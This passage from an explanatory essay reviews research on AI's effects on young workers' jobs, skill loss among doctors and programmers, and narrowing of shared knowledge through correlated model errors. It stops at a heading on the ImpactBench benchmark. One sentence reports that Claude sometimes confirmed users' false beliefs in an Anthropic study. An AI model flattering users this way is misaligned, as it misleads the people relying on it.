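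Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. Adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates barely changed the gap between the most and least exposed young workers, which fell from 17.9 points to 17.8. But their measure of sensitivity relies on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect on office jobs. The gap also remained when they left out technology firms.

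The pandemic explains part of the decline. Employment of young people in exposed occupations boomed in 2020 relative to other occupations, then fell back to roughly its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting for the boom, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years.

Education is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap fell from 18 points to 9, and in a second sample to 6, which was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps the pandemic damaged students' schooling and employers now find graduates less useful. Or perhaps AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes some of AI's own effect. We can't tell from the payroll records which explanation is right.

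Remote work is another possible explanation, since firms may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that accounting for it made little difference, but Lambert and Schindler, using data from job advertisements and professional profiles, found that doing so substantially weakened the link with AI. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to how easily people could do an occupation's work from home.

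Tracing a job loss to one company's model is even harder. Suppose an accountancy firm hires no trainees because Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini can each draft its accounts. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, the firm would use one of the others and still hire no trainees. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model made no difference, even though the firm would have hired trainees if none of the three had been available.

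AI can also affect firms that don't use it. A traditional accountancy firm might stop hiring because it lost clients to a cheaper rival that uses AI, in which case comparing the two firms would understate the harm from AI. Or it might hire good trainees whom the rival turned away, and the comparison would overstate the harm. Some firms may also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work next year, which wouldn't show up in anyone's usage records. Employers' explanations for layoffs aren't always reliable either, since blaming AI can sound better than admitting to a bad year.

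### Would outside testers do better?

A developer could fairly reply that none of this is its fault. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have records on millions of workers and don't sell an AI model, yet they describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. If they can't say how many jobs AI has eliminated, it seems unreasonable to criticise Anthropic or OpenAI for not saying so in a system card.

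As far as attribution goes, this is right, because a university has no AI-free economy to compare with this one either.

The reply is less convincing about noticing that something has changed. The payroll study found a gap among young workers in August 2025, but Anthropic's search seven months later found only a faint sign of it. Anthropic was using a public survey with too few young workers, which explains the difference better than any lack of honesty or skill. When its researchers had good personnel records, as they did for their own colleagues, they found a fall in junior hiring and published it. Access to employment records seems to matter more than who does the analysis.

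Independence still matters because outside economists now depend on Anthropic's decisions about whether to keep publishing the Index and how to define automation. Outsiders also have ties to companies. ADP helps fund the Stanford laboratory where Brynjolfsson and colleagues work, and it may review their paper to protect confidential information, although it has a less obvious stake in the answer than an AI developer does.

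Connecting the two sets of records would be the most useful improvement. ADP removes firms' names from the data it gives researchers, so they cannot tell which employers use AI. A trusted third party could match payroll records with AI developers' records of their business customers and then remove the names. Economists could then see whether hiring changed after a firm started to use Claude or ChatGPT. They would no longer have to guess which firms use AI, but they still could not be sure that AI caused the change, because firms that adopt AI early differ from other firms in many ways.

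Payroll records would not help before release. The first version of the payroll study came out nearly three years after ChatGPT launched, and by then the young people who had failed to get a first job in that time had already moved on to something else.

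## Loss of skill among doctors, programmers and organisations

Payroll records can show that a firm has stopped hiring trainees, but not whether its remaining staff could do the job without AI. The best-known attempt to find this out is a study of bowel examinations in Poland.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the software ran only on some days, and the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

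Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI software was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

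The bigger worry is that the centres also got busier that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, counting those with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors in a hurry would find fewer adenomas, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The fall was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which would be expected if those rates had been partly luck.

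Even with the software running, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may make AI look better than it is, because the doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it. But a change in the patients or the pace of work could also explain the low rate with AI. It is also unclear whether patients were harmed, since the unaided doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

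*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

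This is reassuring but not conclusive. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish fall. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect may be real but temporary. A decline in detecting only the smallest polyps would not show up in the Norwegian figures.

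A third study, which ran for three years, found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Deskilling among experienced doctors is therefore a reasonable suspicion supported by one positive result.

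### What a removal test measures

The Polish and Norwegian studies are both removal tests, in that they measured what people could do without AI after a period of using it. They are imperfect because neither had a randomly chosen group that worked without AI throughout. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the result for each person as

ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ is unaided ability at the start and K₁ is unaided ability after the period of use. The group without AI is necessary because people also improve with practice, forget things and get tired.

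A score taken while the AI is helping cannot replace a test of the person working alone, because it can hide a loss of skill. Suppose an engineer finds 80 of every 100 mistakes in a set of bridge calculations, an AI model finds 90, and each misses mistakes independently of the other. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2 in 100. Some years later the engineer is out of practice and finds only 40, so together they miss 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, or 6 in 100. The engineer's skill has halved, but the joint score has fallen only from 98 to 94. If the office has also bought a model that finds 97 mistakes in 100, the joint score is 98.2, slightly higher than before the engineer's skill declined.

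Companies' usage records have the same weakness, since they do not show what a customer could do alone.

A removal test can detect the loss of a skill people once had, which Budzyń and colleagues were looking for, or a failure to acquire one they would otherwise have learned. Most of the randomised evidence concerns learning.

### Programmers learning a new library

Anthropic supported one of these experiments. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, read code and answer questions about the concepts.

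Anthropic gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, though the difference reported in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. This is a large effect, about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The quiz gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person most needs when checking an AI's code. Programmers without AI encountered a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think the programmers learned from fixing those errors.

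The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. The four who had the assistant write the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. The two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with.

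In the experiment's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. Employers may have the same problem if they try to test what their staff can do without AI.

The participants spent only an hour with Trio, a library unfamiliar to them, so the experiment is limited evidence about loss of skill over a career. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted, and they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for work. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do the whole job to leave people with even less understanding than a chat assistant does.

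The experiment was also cheap, with participants paid $150 each, or $7,800 in total, for a session of at most 75 minutes. A developer could run a similar experiment on every new model before release. It could show that beginners learn less with one model than with another, though a short test would not predict how ten years of use would affect a profession.

### Answers and hints

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with about 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with a GPT-4 tutor that would give them answers, a second used the same model with instructions to offer hints, and a third had no AI. According to Fan, practice scores were 48% higher with the first tutor than without AI, and 127% higher with the second. The students then took an exam alone. Those who had used the answer-giving tutor scored 17% lower than the group that had practised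 without AI, while the hint group scored about the same as that group.

Both tutors looked very successful when judged by practice scores, but even the better one, which more than doubled those scores, brought no detectable gain in the exam. Trattner (2026), in *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, argues that the results depended on who did the thinking. This is plausible, but Fan notes that trials of this kind randomly assign the tutor, not who does the thinking, so they do not prove why the tutor made a difference.

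*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect within 15 minutes. In the first experiment, adults worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had not, and were more likely to skip a problem.

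That result had a flaw, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a person who was bad at fractions could pass with the AI's help. The AI group therefore probably kept more weak participants. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before the AI was available and based exclusions on that test. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The poor results were concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers, who solved 65%, while those who asked for hints solved 76%.

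People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The AI users had missed some practice, and many were probably annoyed to lose the AI's help in a task that paid the same whether or not they tried. The experiment is better evidence about effort than about lasting skill, though a person who stops making an effort will eventually lose skill too.

Other trials found that using AI improved people's skills. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for people who had asked for explanations but not for those who had asked for finished text. In another trial, with 968 participants, people who practised empathic conversation while an AI judged and coached them improved by nearly one standard deviation.

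AI seems to damage learning when it takes over the part of a task that people would have learned from, rather than whenever they use it. Developers have some control over this. A company could give students hints by default, or at least test the effect of doing so.

Most of the trials were short, but *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers nearly three years of ordinary use of a commercial mathematics platform after the release of ChatGPT. Students came to spend less time on the kinds of problem that a chatbot could easily solve. Their scores on those problems rose when they worked unsupervised but fell when they were supervised. Without the supervised tests, the platform's data would have suggested that students were improving.

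General chatbots have no built-in supervised tests. Fan found no study that links many people's use of such a chatbot to what the same people can later do alone. Fan proposes a study that would ask users for permission to link their usage records to independent tests, and would randomly vary whether the AI gives answers or hints. Only the developers can run such a study at full scale.

### From ten trainees a year to five

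An organisation can lose a skill when the people who have it retire, even if none of its staff become worse at anything. A removal test on the remaining staff might not detect this, because each of them could pass.

An engineering office with 100 qualified staff might lose ten of them a year and take on ten trainees a year, who each need five years to qualify. If the office started using an AI model for routine calculations and halved its intake to five, it would still have 100 qualified staff for the first five years, because ten trainees who started before the cut would qualify each year. From the sixth year only five would qualify each year, and the number of qualified staff would fall by five a year.

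| End of year | Trainees | Qualified staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 25 | 100 |
| 6 | 25 | 95 |
| 10 | 25 | 75 |

If AI lets each engineer do a third more work, the 75 who remain after ten years will produce as much as 100 did before. Clients will still receive their drawings on time, and the accounts will look better than before.

Repairing the damage is as slow as causing it. Suppose the director notices the first drop, at the end of the sixth year, and immediately goes back to hiring ten trainees a year. The first of them take five years to qualify, and the office keeps losing five people a year until it has 70. If the director waits until the end of the tenth year, the office shrinks to 50. In both cases it then stays that size unless it takes on more than ten trainees a year, with fewer senior engineers to teach them.

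The number of trainees falls in the first year, so anyone tracking it would have five years' warning. A fall in junior hiring, like the one in American payroll records, is therefore worth watching even while total employment is growing.

This example ignores that real organisations can hire from competitors, keep people past retirement or shorten the training, and that AI may help trainees learn faster. But hiring from competitors does not work if the whole profession has made the same cut. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* calls the early stage "capability masking", when managers see plausible AI output and conclude that they have replaced the skill behind it.

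Vladimír Šucha, a former head of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, thinks that institutions lose skill faster than individuals do. In *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* (2026), he argues that a person can feel that they are relying too much on a tool and stop, whereas an institution saves money immediately and the harm appears later, when the managers who made the decision may have moved on. Šucha is too optimistic about individuals. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had made them faster. People who can misjudge their speed on work they have just finished may well also misjudge a skill they have not used for a year.

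### A dependency index and flying by hand

Šucha proposes that institutions regularly test what their staff can do without AI and track the dependency index, which is the gap between their performance with and without it. Most of what institutions normally measure, such as the number of cases closed, is output that AI helps to maintain. A British government trial with 20,000 civil servants found that an AI assistant saved each of them about 26 minutes a day. That finding is useful, but it does not show whether they could still spot a bad argument in a briefing.

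The gap between staff's scores with and without AI can mislead on its own. If staff score 80 with AI and 60 without, and a better model raises the first score to 95, the gap grows from 20 to 35 although nobody has lost any skill. If the scores instead fall to 70 and 50, the gap is still 20 although staff have become less skilled. An institution should therefore record both scores, as van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend for hospitals in a published letter about the Polish colonoscopy study. It should also record headcount alongside the index, because the average unaided score in the engineering office could stay at 60 while the office lost a quarter of its engineers.

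Trattner writes that in 2013 American regulators urged airlines to have crews fly by hand more often, because automation had made flying safer but had also let pilots' skills erode. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that doctors likewise spend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI turned off.

If AI helps doctors find growths, patients examined on days when doctors practise without it get slightly worse care so that later patients are safer. A good simulator, where one exists, avoids this problem. Manual practice also helps only people who have already learned the skill, so it would not help the trainees whom the engineering office never hired.

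Neither measure requires anything from the company that built the model. A hospital or ministry can test its own staff, and arguably should, because it knows which skills it will need in an emergency. It is less clear who would make it do so. In *Preserving Human Agency in the Age of AI* (March 2026), Šucha asked a network of skills-forecasting specialists which abilities people are losing and whether anyone measures the loss. Šucha pointed out that forecasters usually ask only which new skills people will need.

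### When losing a skill does no harm

People have always given up skills that machines made unnecessary, such as harnessing a horse or, in Sharma and colleagues' example, navigating by the stars. A dependency index that counted every lost skill as damage would flag all useful technology as harmful.

Van de Sande and colleagues object to the alarming reading of the Polish study. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less because a tool does it reliably, and give more attention to other parts. A doctor who no longer scans every frame for growths might inspect the folds of the bowel more thoroughly. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to keep the skills it needs when the AI is unavailable, working badly or misleading.

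The argument is sound in principle, but the Polish figures give it little support. If the doctors had moved their effort somewhere more useful, overall results should have held steady or improved. After the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in about 24% of all examinations, including those done with AI and those done without, compared with 28.4% before. The change in patients and workload may explain both this drop and the fall in unaided detection.

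Whether a loss is worth accepting also depends on how often the tool is available. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that this is right, that the 6-point loss without AI is real, and that AI is on in a share p of examinations. Detection improves overall if

8.1 × p > 6.0 × (1 − p),

which means that p must exceed about 43%. But if the doctors in those trials had already lost 6 points, AI raised detection by only 2.1 points above their original level. Then p must exceed 74%. A hospital that uses the software on half its examinations would gain in the first case and lose in the second.

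An average can still hide the rare failure that matters most, so it helps to ask whether anyone would notice if the tool were wrong. Someone who has forgotten long division can check a calculator with a rough estimate or a second calculator. A ship's crew can usually detect a false satellite position by checking the coastline and the radar. But a wrong load calculation for a bridge may look exactly like a right one, and the bridge may stand for twenty years before the mistake matters.

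An organisation can test for loss of skill by slipping known errors into the AI's work and counting how many its staff catch. It may not matter that staff can no longer do the whole calculation by hand if they catch nearly all the errors. But if they miss most of them, the organisation has lost a skill it still needs, even if the AI has not yet made a serious mistake.

How long a skill takes to recover also matters. Navigation by the stars is in textbooks, so a navy that wanted it back could train a few officers while everyone else relied on satellites. Šucha's examples, such as knowing which line in a budget hides a real problem, are harder to write down. People learn these skills over years from experienced colleagues, so an organisation that waits until it needs one may have nobody left to teach it.

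## Shared errors and narrower public knowledge

A doctor or programmer who loses a skill does worse work without AI. Epistemic degradation, by contrast, can happen even while each person's work improves, because public knowledge also depends on how much people's ideas and mistakes differ.

### Better stories that resemble one another

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, to have the option of asking GPT-4 for one story idea, or to have the option of asking it for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

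Writers who could request five ideas produced stories that scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than the stories of people working alone. Usefulness here meant roughly how suitable and publishable a story was. The writers who scored as least creative on a word test beforehand gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser compared the stories using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Writers with access to AI produced stories closer to the average of their group. Their similarity scores were higher by less than one point on a 100-point scale, but the scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range.

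Someone who read only one of these stories would find nothing wrong with it. Each writer has a good reason to keep using the AI, which is why Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. Their design may have exaggerated the effect, though, because every writer with the same topic used the same fixed GPT-4 prompt. People who write their own prompts might get more varied ideas.

Later studies mostly agree. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) presents four studies in which ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less diverse than human ideas, though the gap ranged from small to very large. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports similar results for essays and brainstorming. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) says that most of this research covers only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users. It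 is therefore hard to say how large the effect is in everyday use.

### A majority vote of 101 people

If stories become more alike, readers may get bored. If mistakes become more alike, people lose the chance to correct each other.

Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question of fact. Each judges independently and is right 70% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least 51 people are wrong, which happens about once in 77,000 questions. Now suppose they all repeat the same AI model's answer, which is right 80% of the time. Each person is right more often, but the majority is wrong one time in five. A factual accuracy test would record only the rise in individual accuracy from 70% to 80%.

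The majority can become unreliable long before everyone uses the model:

| People who repeat the model's answer | Average accuracy per person | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 72% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 73% | 12% |
| 40 | 74% | 20% |
| 101 | 80% | 20% |

If 40 of 101 people repeat the model's answer, the other 61 judge for themselves. When the model is wrong, 51 of those 61 must be right for the majority to be correct, but on average only about 43 are.

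The first row relies on the Condorcet jury theorem, a result about majority votes. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions, one of which is that voters are not influenced by each other or by anything else they share. Real people have never met that condition, since they read the same newspapers and textbooks. In a standard model of correlated votes, a correlation of just 0.1 between any two voters' mistakes makes the majority wrong about one time in ten. With that more realistic crowd as the baseline, the AI model in the example doubles the error rate instead of multiplying it by thousands, and a model that was right 99% of the time would reduce it.

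Societies also settle most facts by relying on editors, courts and scientists to find mistakes, rather than by voting. But somebody still has to doubt a wrong answer before anyone will check it.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

People could restore some independence by using different AI models, if those models made different mistakes. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would produce a correct majority about 94% of the time, according to a calculation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026).

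Actual models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement above 33% is to be expected, because some wrong answers are tempting to people too. More worryingly, models with higher accuracy shared more of their errors,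 even when they came from different companies.

These studies measured models' answers, but did not show whether people now share the models' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tried to test this. On 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro then checked whether human forecasters had moved towards the models' predictions on 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They had, but no more than would be expected from people learning the truth as events unfolded.

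This null result is weak evidence, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' forecasts. The human forecasts from before ChatGPT already had a similar pattern of bias, which suggests the models learned some of their mistakes from people.

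The best-known evidence on questions without a right answer is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models and reported average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the study did not measure how similar people's answers would be. Two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the 0.8 threshold that Jiang and colleagues used as a sign of convergence.

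Some of the effect remains despite this criticism, since pairs in the original study passed the threshold two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. People like that metaphor too, but neither study measured how often they use it.

### The range of topics in science

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. But a batch of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than a batch of other papers.

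As in the story experiment, individuals gained but the overall result was narrower. However, Hao and colleagues compared two groups of papers, and the AI group was less than 1% of the total. If scientists wrote those papers in addition to what they would have written anyway, science as a whole could have covered just as many topics as before. Most of the AI papers also used older methods, such as image recognition, instead of language models.

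Studies of whole fields have found little narrowing of research since ChatGPT's release. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity was flat in physics and mathematics, and in computer science it had been falling steadily since long before 2022. Much of the apparent sharp fall in the health and life sciences came from standard passages, such as licensing notices, that more journals now include. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found some broadening in a sample of 775,323 scientists, mostly from biomedical fields. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025.

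There is better evidence that scientific writing has become more uniform. *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) compared more than 26,000 papers with samples of work from the five years before each one. The share of text that closely resembled earlier work averaged 0.43% from 2015 to 2020 and reached 1.34% in 2025. The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, though ChatGPT may have sped it up. Scientists may still be writing about as wide a range of topics as before, but in more similar sentences.

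### Questions that people no longer post

When a programmer asks a question on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, the answer stays online for the next person with the same problem. AI developers also train models on such answers. If the programmer asks ChatGPT instead, there is usually no public record.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) summarises an economic model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar of how AI could reduce shared knowledge. In the model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. AI gives them good answers for their own use without adding to shared knowledge, so they make less effort and shared knowledge shrinks. Beyond a certain point, a more accurate AI can leave people worse off. This result is theoretical and holds only if people greatly reduce their effort when AI helps them.

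Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), and newer users accounted for most of the drop. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that basic questions fell from about a third of questions about the programming language Python before ChatGPT to 7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

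Losing basic questions may do little harm, since people had already answered many of them several times. The decline looks worse on a smaller sister site about the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that yearly questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and that the typical wait for a first answer grew from about 3 hours to 13. But many of the site's most experienced members had stopped answering before ChatGPT existed, so AI explains only part of the decline.

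Existing trends can also mislead researchers about larger sites. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities where people seek practical advice with 90 about hobbies such as knitting. In the six months after ChatGPT launched, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the others, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis for 66 earlier dates on which nothing had launched. Some of these dates produced "effects" as large as those other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT.

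The evidence on Wikipedia is also mixed. Studies of page views "loosely suggest" a fall after ChatGPT's release, according to *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026). A loss of readers could eventually reduce the number of editors, but that is an inference. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites estimates that a growing share of new articles contains AI-generated text. If editors miss errors in that text, developers may train later models on those errors.

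### What tests of accuracy, flattery and political balance catch

Developers' existing tests protect public knowledge in some ways. A factual accuracy test can find an error before millions of people hear it, so the test becomes more valuable as more people rely on the model.

Better accuracy also reduces the number of errors that models share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

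p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.5, they both accept 12%. Halving the error rates brings this down to 5.5%. Removing the correlation would bring it down to 4%, but that is hard to do in practice. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one made almost no difference in the tests by Gorbett and colleagues. With one method the models shared 8.9% of false claims instead of 9.8%, and with another 8.9% instead of 8.4%.

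An accuracy score can't show which questions a model gets wrong. Two models that each score 90% might fail on the same questions or on completely different ones, and a society that uses both is much safer if their errors differ.

Tests for sycophancy can catch a model that confirms a user's false belief, as Claude sometimes did in Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations. A sycophantic model's errors vary with what its users believe. A model that gives the same answer whatever the user believes is better for nearly every user, but when that answer is wrong, everyone who asks gets the same error.

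Tests for political balance check whether a model treats similar requests from the left and the right the same way, so they can catch a model that would push millions of readers toward one side. A model could pass these tests and still give every reader the same two arguments for each side, so that over time few people remember any others.

AI can also make public beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average among 2,190 Americans who believed in one, and the effect had not faded two months later. These people's views presumably became more alike as they became more accurate, so a measure that treated all agreement as harmful would have counted this improvement as harm. For questions of fact, researchers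 should measure how often people and models share errors. The variety of their answers matters more for stories, designs and research ideas.

### Measuring diversity and shared error

A developer could measure the variety of a model's ideas alone, before release. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, propose the ratio

(1 − A) ÷ (1 − H),

where A is the average similarity between two of the model's answers to the same task and H is the average similarity between two people's answers. A score of 1 means that the model's answers are as varied as people's. This supplies the human comparison that Jiang and colleagues lacked.

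Azad and Baten tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. All three models scored below 1 on every task. GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 on slogans, but this rose to about 0.93 when the researchers told it to answer as people with different personalities. Fifty answers per task were enough for a stable result, and the human slogans came from 95 people who each spent three minutes on them, so a developer could run this test for every release.

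The score depends heavily on how testers define similarity. Claude's suggested uses for everyday objects scored 0.31 when the researchers compared embeddings, but 0.72 when they counted how often two answers gave the same use. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) warns that embeddings may miss differences that human readers would notice. Comparing vocabulary can understate diversity too, as when licensing notices made the topics of biomedical papers look more alike than they were. The ratio also describes only what a model suggests, and people may edit or reject its ideas.

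A developer could measure shared errors almost as easily, by giving the same factual questions to its own model and its competitors' public ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the result as a number of independent votes, and found that nine AI models grading the same material were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent graders. Outsiders can check such figures, since Kim and colleagues analyzed answers from public leaderboards.

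To find out whether people hold the same false beliefs, researchers would have to ask the same questions of users of different models and people who use none, and repeat this for years. One developer could not do this alone, because it can survey its own customers but has no special access to anyone else.

Anyone can monitor the sites that models learn from by tracking questions, waiting times and active editors in public records, ideally with comparison groups like those on Reddit. Developers have data missing from those records, which they could use to estimate how many coding questions people now ask a chatbot and how often users go on to visit the sources behind an answer. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses search traffic to matched language versions of Wikipedia articles and finds that Google's AI summaries can reduce visits to the sources they draw on. Without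 the developers' figures, a researcher who sees questions fall from 8,316 to 873 can't tell how many of the programmers who no longer post got a good answer elsewhere and how many just stopped asking.

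## ImpactBench, a benchmark built outside the companies

Developers run most of the tests in their system cards and mostly choose what to measure. In October 2026, the MIT Media Lab and partners at the University of Southern California, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Psychology of Technology Institute released ImpactBench, a benchmark for which outsiders chose what to measure. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) describe how they tested whether AI models treat users in ways that are good or bad for them. ImpactBench otherwise works much like developers' own tests, so it shows how much changes when different people choose what to measure.

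### From a worry to a score

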